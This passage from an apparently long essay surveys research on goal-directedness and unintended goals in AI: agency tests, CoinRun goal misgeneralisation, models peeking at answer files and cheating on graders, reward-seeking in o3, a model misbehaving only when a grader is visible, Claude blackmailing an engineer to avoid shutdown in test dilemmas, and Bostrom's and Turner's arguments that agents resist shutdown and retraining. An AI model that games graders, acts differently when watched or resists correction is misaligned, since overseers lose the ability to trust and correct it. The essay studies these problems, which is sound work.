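where G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule, averaged over the possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle were a device, it would choose each move based on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. If it were an agent, it would take the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, G was about 940 times as large as D, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. The test still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it followed the walls, the test classified it as a device, although an observer might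 have said that it wanted to avoid them.

This only partly answers the complaint about convenience. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, since it depends on which descriptions the observer starts with. Their list of goals contained only the four balloons. If the triangle had been trying to visit every corner of the grid, the method might have classed it as a device because that goal was not on the list.

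*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes another difficulty. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does just what an agent trying to stop the water would do, so a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

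Their main example is a mouse on ice between two corridors. Whichever corridor it chooses, it has a 75% chance of ending up there and a 25% chance of slipping into the other one. The cheese is in the right corridor with a probability of 90% and otherwise in the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

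so a mouse that is after cheese should choose right. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up in the corridor it didn't choose 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and the mouse should choose left, although the cheese is still usually on the right. The test is fair only if the mouse can learn about the change, for example over many trials. If it then switches to choosing left, it is steering toward the cheese. If it goes on choosing right, it may only have a habit of turning right.

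This test is strict. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. The thermostat will keep switching the machine on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat counts as an agent *together with* the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy stops adapting once training ends. The homing missile also fails the test, because if a mechanic crosses the wires to its fins, it will turn away from the aeroplane.

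Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever process created them, which gives some support to premise 2, the claim that a machine's purposes come from people. But that process may be a training run that reached a result nobody chose, and the missile with its wiring intact still follows a swerving aeroplane. AI agents built on language models can also adapt without their weights changing. If the invoice agent reads a note warning that the "send" button now deletes messages, it may well find another way to send its reminders.

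### A score for the mouse

Kenton's test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a particular goal. In its example, which has no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

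Their measure compares two ways of predicting the mouse's choice. One is to guess at random. The other is to suppose that the mouse is after the cheese but makes some mistakes. To model this, they make the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × U), where U is 1 if the action gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese, with 0 for a mouse that chooses at random. Of all the ways of behaving that would get the cheese equally often, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse. "Entropy" is the technical term for this randomness, and the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n actions,

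MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where p(a) is the predicted probability of the action the mouse actually takes.

The best value of β here is ln 2, or about 0.69. It gives the two actions weights of 2 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that the mouse goes toward the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average of ln p(a) is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its choice is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

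The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, not how much it wants the cheese. When MacDermott and colleagues made a goal in a small simulated world easier to reach, the score for pursuing it fell, because succeeding at something easy is weaker evidence of trying. The score also depends on which goal the experimenter tests for. A mouse looking for warmth may get a low score for cheese, however single-minded it is. Anything that always responds the same way to the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces.

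The score also cannot separate goals that have always coincided. If the cheese has always been on the right, "get the cheese" and "turn right" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, and only moving the cheese can tell them apart. Goal misgeneralisation can go unnoticed in training for the same reason.

### Whether any measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. It wanders in the same way as a mouse with no interest in cheese, and MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness scores both 0.

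Rajcic and Søgaard also think there is often no clear answer to what a system's goal is. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To find out, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

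They are right that no experiment will single out one description of a goal, but the same is true of people. A man walking to the shop may want milk, breakfast or a few minutes out of the house, but his family can still predict that he will try another shop if the first is closed. Experiments can also rule descriptions out. If the mouse follows the cheese when it is moved, that counts against "turn right", and if it ignores an olive, it isn't after just any food. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example from AI safety, a language model tries to block administrators' access to its weights. It may be unclear whether its goal is to keep out these administrators or all administrators, but both descriptions predict that it will try to keep these ones out.

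### Stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how far models use their abilities to achieve a goal. A system that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be trying, and they wanted to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result they would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

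In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It could measure a block's height as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its measurements allow.

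Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of blocks when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to use its full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

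Much more capable models have since replaced these eight, so the scores are out of date. A more lasting limitation for the dispute about unintended goals is that the study tested only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model could therefore get a low score because it was pursuing a different goal.

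### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just habitually heading for one corner.

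Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. The researchers suggest the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with making progress in games.

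"Distraction" is probably a better word for the key's effect on the model than "desire", which would be an exaggeration. The model usually left the key alone, and the researchers did not test whether it would go around a new obstacle to get one. Still, nobody had asked the model to collect useless keys, and its attraction to them apparently came from its training, not its instructions.

To study the model's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they put the goal less than two squares from its true position. On average across grid sizes, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often made mistakes because it had a poor map, not because it had stopped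 pursuing the goal. Some of these moves may fit the reconstructed grid by chance, since there are only four directions and often two of them lead toward the goal. The researchers also failed to change the model's moves by altering a single layer of the activity that the probe had read, so they have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

### Steering toward an end and owning it

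A system could pass every one of these tests without understanding anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory (2025)* adopts a definition based on Kenton's and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns how a system works, not whether it experiences anything. Arghal's probe comes somewhat closer to testing for understanding, since it found signs of the goal's position inside the model. But Searle would say that, however good the probe, a map inside a computer still needs somebody to read it as a map.

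The tests also don't show whose goal it is. Much like Nicholson, Nahas argues that a goal must belong to an agent, who benefits when it is achieved, and that cybernetics left this agent out. A captain can find out whether the torpedo is following him by repeatedly changing course, but no manoeuvre will show whether the torpedo would benefit from hitting the ship.

Defenders of the incoherence argument care most about this kind of ownership, because premise 3 is that a machine that broke free would have purposes *of its own*. They can accept every result from the mice, the blocks and the grids and still deny that any of these systems has such a purpose. People who hold the unintended-goals view can agree, because they care about steering for a different reason. A court may later need to know whether anyone meant to kill the man in Rosenblueth and Wiener's example, but while he is on the road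 he needs to know whether the car will turn when he does. People who hold the unintended-goals view likewise want to know what a system will do when somebody gets in its way, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

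## How training can produce goals that nobody chose

Experiments can show that a system is steering toward something nobody wanted, but not how it came to do so. Much of the explanation lies in training. Designers first turn what they want into a training objective, and a learning procedure then adjusts the system to score well on it. Either step can fail to preserve what the designers wanted.

A robot that waters a neighbourhood's gardens could go wrong in two ways. Its engineers want healthy plants, but they might reward it for how green each garden looks in photographs. The robot could then score very well by spending its days at the one house with a plastic lawn. AI researchers call this misspecification, because the engineers chose the wrong objective. Suppose instead that a botanist inspects every plant and the robot's score is the number of healthy ones. A robot trained in a drought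 may still learn to keep the soil wet, and it will score perfectly until a rainy summer, when the plants need the soil to dry out. In this case the objective was right, but the robot learned a different goal that earned the same score during training.

The score can show which step went wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system with a misspecified objective misbehaves while scoring well, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores badly when circumstances change. The robot on the plastic lawn gets a top score while the roses die next door, but the robot in the rainy summer is failing by the engineers' own measure.

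### Peeking at the answers

Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test by Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Goodfire gave AI models a series of maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded the models for correct answers, and they learned to open the file almost every time.

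Suppose a model is told not to peek at the answers to a set of puzzles, but it earns one point for each correct answer whether or not it peeks. It gets 60% of the puzzles right by honest work and all of them right by peeking, and at first it peeks half the time, so its average score is 0.8. Attempts with peeking score 0.2 above that, and honest attempts average 0.2 below it. A learning procedure that makes above-average attempts more likely will therefore make peeking more likely, until honest attempts have almost disappeared.

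Samuel could fairly say that this behaviour came from people, since people decided to reward correct answers. But people also told the model not to look, and because the score counted only correct answers, training favoured those over following the instruction. Goodfire changed the score to penalise cheating, which it detected with a probe of the model's internal activity. This sharply reduced the cheating, though so far Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

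Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. Some developers have made it much rarer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies had double-digit rates. Gray Swan warns that low rates still add up, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 50 chances a day and the benchmark rates held, it would cheat about twice in a five-day week at 0.8% and about twice a day at 4.1%.

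Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training language models on human ratings, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. Developers can penalise only the cheating they catch, so the penalty adds a second misspecified objective, which is to avoid getting caught.

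### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on the second step uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the learning procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen, and it trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

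The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This was goal misgeneralisation rather than misspecification, because the researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, which was getting the coin. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

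A later rerun shows how easy this is to miss when an agent often succeeds. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. Coins often lie on the way to the right-hand end, however, and a baseline agent got 55.50% of them. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. When the coin was out of its way, the trained agent went past without collecting it.

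Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training on levels with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth. These results are encouraging, but the remedy depends on knowing which coincidence to break. The garden robot's engineers could have corrected its goal by including one wet week in its training, but only if they had thought of rain.

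Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to seek the wall or to go right, since the coin had always been beside a wall as well as on the right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The learning method also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the game is going. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same levels and the same reward.

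### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. Every maze had different walls, so no fixed sequence of turns could have taken it there each time. That makes its behavior easier to call a goal than "go right," which may seem too crude because a wind-up toy also goes in one direction.

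In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer colour to shape, and the researchers had not chosen between them. The preference came from how that kind of network learns.

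The last of these experiments shows how a means can turn into an end. An agent collected keys to open chests, but got points only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had. OpenAI's language model in Arghal's grids also picked up useless keys, though much less often.

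### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Before these experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had proposed a more worrying possibility, that a trained network could itself be an optimiser. An optimiser searches through possibilities for one that does well by some objective. The learning procedure that trains a network is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that raise the score. The finished network usually isn't. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs makes few mistakes because the learning procedure searched for good weights, but the network doesn't do any searching itself.

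Training might give some networks a goal that nobody chose. Suppose a delivery company trains a network to route its vans and scores it on parcels delivered by six o'clock. The network could learn many rules of thumb. It could also learn to compare possible routes and pick the one with the most stops per hour. Nobody chose this measure, but training would preserve it as long as vans that stopped more often delivered more parcels. If the company then expanded into the countryside, the network might keep its vans circling the nearest town because the stops there are closer together.

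The paper calls the learning procedure the base optimiser and a network of this kind a mesa-optimiser. The problem of "inner alignment" is getting the network's own objective to match the intended one. The paper notes that all AI systems "are optimized for something (have a purpose)", but that they may or may not optimise *for* anything themselves. The van network's function is to deliver parcels, even if it searches for something else. The incoherence argument blurs this distinction between function and goal.

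A learned optimiser would matter because its search could find new ways to get the same result in strange situations, where rules of thumb tend to fail. But Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show a learned optimiser, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without one. An agent that goes to the wrong corner of a maze may have learned a good set of responses to mazes without internally comparing routes. Today's language models do write out plans and compare them, so search by a trained system is no longer hypothetical. It is harder to establish that one stable objective, which nobody chose, governs the comparison.

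### Natural selection and contraception

People who take this possibility seriously often cite human evolution as a case where it has happened. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring, but the humans it produced judge their plans by quite different standards. Langosco and colleagues write that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants. Many use contraception, which lets them have sex without having the children through whom the desire for sex spread.

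Selection would produce such substitutes because a meal gives feedback several times a day, whereas grandchildren take decades and depend on many other things. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, who observed that a learner with limited experience often does better on the real objective if it trains on a substitute. A substitute goal can therefore be sensible, and it may cause no trouble until pursuing it stops serving the real objective.

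Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison between natural selection and AI training central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that a creature's tastes can have unexpected results once it can make things that did not exist while selection was shaping it. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to energy, but their descendants learned chemistry and made sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Nobody watching the ancestors could easily have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's preferences to be related to its training in equally unpredictable ways, and think the AI would act on those preferences once it could.

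Natural selection has no purposes, as Searle insisted, so contraception does not defy anyone's wishes. This is an objection to comparing evolution with training, but the procedure that trains a network has no purposes either. It is arithmetic, and the purposes belong to the people who run it. The comparison requires only that a process that keeps whatever scores well can produce something that aims at something other than a high score.

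A better objection is that selection and training work differently. Selection acts on genes, which only build a brain that then learns from a lifetime of experience not itself subject to selection. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. Developers can also look ahead by testing the system in invented situations it has never met and then retraining it, whereas natural selection could not prepare our ancestors for the contraceptive pill. Dog breeders, who can also look ahead, have been fairly successful at producing gentle dogs.

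This is a strong reason not to treat human history as a forecast. Evolution is a single case, and it gives no estimate of how often trained systems will acquire unintended goals or how far those goals will be from the intended ones. It does show that such goals can arise, as does the CoinRun experiment, on a much smaller scale but with an actual training procedure. The developers' advantage holds for situations they know to test, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the situations nobody thinks of.

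### Traits that hitchhike

Biologists have a formula for selection that says nothing about purposes, and AI researchers have started applying it to training. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

change = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in an individual, w is the individual's success, w̄ is the average success, and Δz is how much the trait changes between parent and offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to do better. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect copying.

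In training, the individuals are a model's attempts at a task, and their success is the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and 60% of these are right, compared with 40% of the rest. Restating the question doesn't help, but careful answers happen to start that way. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the simplest case, where copying is perfect and answers multiply in proportion to their reward, the share that restate the question rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If the success rates stay the same, another round raises it to 69%. The habit spreads, even though it isn't what is being rewarded, because it tends to occur in careful answers, which are right more often.

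*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether this formula describes what happens inside a real language model. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked patterns in its internal activity at the twelfth layer. Training could alter only the later layers, so the same text would always produce the same measurements, and a pattern could become more common only if the model wrote different texts. The formula accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps. Patterns that went with correct answers at the start were more likely to spread, but this initial link did not predict exactly how far they spread.

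Researchers at several organisations want to use such formulas to find out which features of training make bad traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies these pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, in which an AI system reasons about what will earn reward instead of doing things that happen to earn it. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

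An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a habit that works on only one task starts out 1,000 times as common as the strategy of working out what the grader checks, and each round of training doubles whatever succeeded. After 20 rounds on that task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own equally common habit, each habit doubles only twice. Working out what the grader checks succeeds on every task, so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one of the habits.

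However, trying to do what the user asked also works on nearly every task, so variety in the training tasks favours it as much as reward-seeking. The argument gives a reason to expect reward-seeking in particular only where graders reward something other than what the user wanted, as with Goodfire's puzzles.

### What the grader rewards

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

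Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve claims placed in its prompt or recognise a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

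Researchers tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

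Other tests used morally neutral choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to put in a program. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to whatever they had read. In a separate experiment, an open model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

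This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a preference its developers did not intend, but it comes from unfinished model versions without safety training. Højmark and colleagues' tests also can't distinguish pleasing the grader for its own sake from pleasing it for some further reason. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it.

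### From insecure code to bad advice

Reward-seeking matters less if it stays within graded tasks, and the evidence on how far learned misbehaviour spreads is mixed. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave finished language models further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of code with hidden security flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model then suggested trying random expired medicines when a bored user asked for something to do, offered ideas for making money that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

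None of this was in the training examples. The best model the researchers tested, GPT-4o, gave such answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions, so the change was broad but inconsistent. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have generalized less from the code than from the character of someone who would give it to an unsuspecting user. Some of the same researchers later trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

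An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026 had a different result. Astral Codex Ten reports that Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, on the worst tasks they could find, including malformed ones that encouraged cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated inventively on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

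The two results suggest different dangers. Betley's models acquired a bad character that could show up anywhere, which makes it easy to notice. Hacker Opus behaved well until a request looked like a test. A developer who checked it only in ordinary conversation would have found nothing wrong.

### Training on reasons

Good habits may spread in the same way as bad ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, thought Betley's result might be very good news for this reason. Anthropic has since produced some of the best evidence that good habits can spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which models in fictional dilemmas took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

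The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. That text included a lot of science fiction about AI behaving badly. One piece of supporting evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the developers had not rewarded blackmail, and the model had learned the pattern from novelists who never meant to train an AI.

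Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this training text lowered it to about 1%.

Examples in which a *user* faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as the dilemmas with reasons, and took about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning.

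These results are evidence that training can improve a model's behaviour beyond the situations it was trained on. They also show that a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating, and they say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

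### Defect or goal

Critics of the unintended-goals view can accept all these experiments and reply that they show defects in human work, and that talking about what the machine wants distracts from those defects. Somebody put every coin on the right, left the answer file where the model could open it, or chose training text full of stories about murderous robots. In each case, better work fixed or reduced the problem.

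The reply is right about who was at fault. But the engineers' mistake could be that they built a system that pursues the wrong goal, so showing that they made a mistake doesn't show that the system has no goal. To find out whether it has one, we have to look at how it behaves when circumstances change.

A system that has merely lost an ability does worse at everything that depends on it. To distinguish this from efficient pursuit of the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues used a method by Orseau and colleagues that estimates whether behavior comes from an agent or a device. In simulated paths through a grid, a path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to the right square. A path that wandered after the starting point changed had a probability of only 0.07.

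If developers block one way of reaching a goal, a system that has that goal should find another, whereas a simple fault should disappear once someone repairs it. Christiano claims that models penalised for cheating sometimes cheat more cleverly. This would be evidence of a goal if the same model changed its method but kept its aim. Under Kenton's test, the system should also switch actions if it learns that a different one now leads to the outcome.

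The cases differ widely by these standards. Betley's models gave nasty answers on unrelated subjects, but nothing suggests that the answers served any one outcome, so "defect" describes them better than "goal". The CoinRun agent is a borderline case, since it overcame obstacles but kept to a single direction. The late version of o3 changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, although nobody tested how it would respond to an obstacle. The maze agent found new routes to the upper right corner through wall layouts it had never seen. An engineer could correctly call it defective and still expect it to go to that corner.

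## Why an unintended goal could set a system against correction

The maze agent that heads for the wrong corner does nothing to stop its engineers from retraining it. Its only input is a picture of a maze, so it has no information about the engineers, and they can correct its unwanted goal once they notice it. A system that could predict what its engineers were about to do might try to stop them from retraining it or switching it off, because either could prevent it from achieving its goal.

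### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If the thesis is right, a system could be clever enough to outwit its engineers and still pursue a silly goal. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

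Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve almost any goal, just as a good accountant's skills would be equally useful to a charity or a drug cartel. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to store a complicated goal, or one whose urgent goal is to be stupid and which therefore may not stay intelligent for long.

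The thesis allows for unreasonable goals. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at acting on it, for example by getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

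Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent system whatever goal one likes may still be hard in practice. How often training will produce a bad goal is a separate question, to be studied through experiments like CoinRun. If Bostrom is right, though, developers cannot count on a system to lose a bad goal as it becomes more capable.

### Means that suit many ends

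Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, and acquiring resources. Omohundro, whose example was the chess robot that resists being unplugged, had already made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

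The subgoal of keeping the same final goals matters most for correction. Suppose a much more capable version of the garden robot still had the goal of making the soil as wet as possible, and its engineers planned to retrain it to look after the plants instead. The robot would predict that the soil would be drier after retraining. By its current goal, that would be a bad outcome, so it would have a reason to avoid being retrained.

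The same reasoning applies to good goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants it to burn books. If the arsonist changed the agent's goal, the agent would work against everything it now values. Omohundro also expects capable systems to treat barriers as problems to solve. If designers made a system unwilling to alter its own code, for example, it might build another program to do what it won't do itself.

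There are exceptions here too. Bostrom points out that an agent might change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. It might let people switch off one server but resist an attempt to change every copy's goal.

A modest goal does not necessarily prevent the problem. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. But where resources are hard to acquire, many agents would have no reason to gather more than they needed.

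A system can also cooperate as a means to an end. One whose goal is to calculate pi may do what people ask because they supply its electricity. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by acting against them. A long record of obedience would be weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed people for electricity.

### Nine outcomes against one

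*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose somebody is about to shut an agent down. If the agent allows it, the only possible outcome is that it stays off. If it prevents the shutdown, it can bring about any of nine other outcomes.

We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we choose one at random by giving each of the ten outcomes a random score. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest score, so

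P(shutdown is best) = 1/10

P(one of the other nine is best) = 9/10

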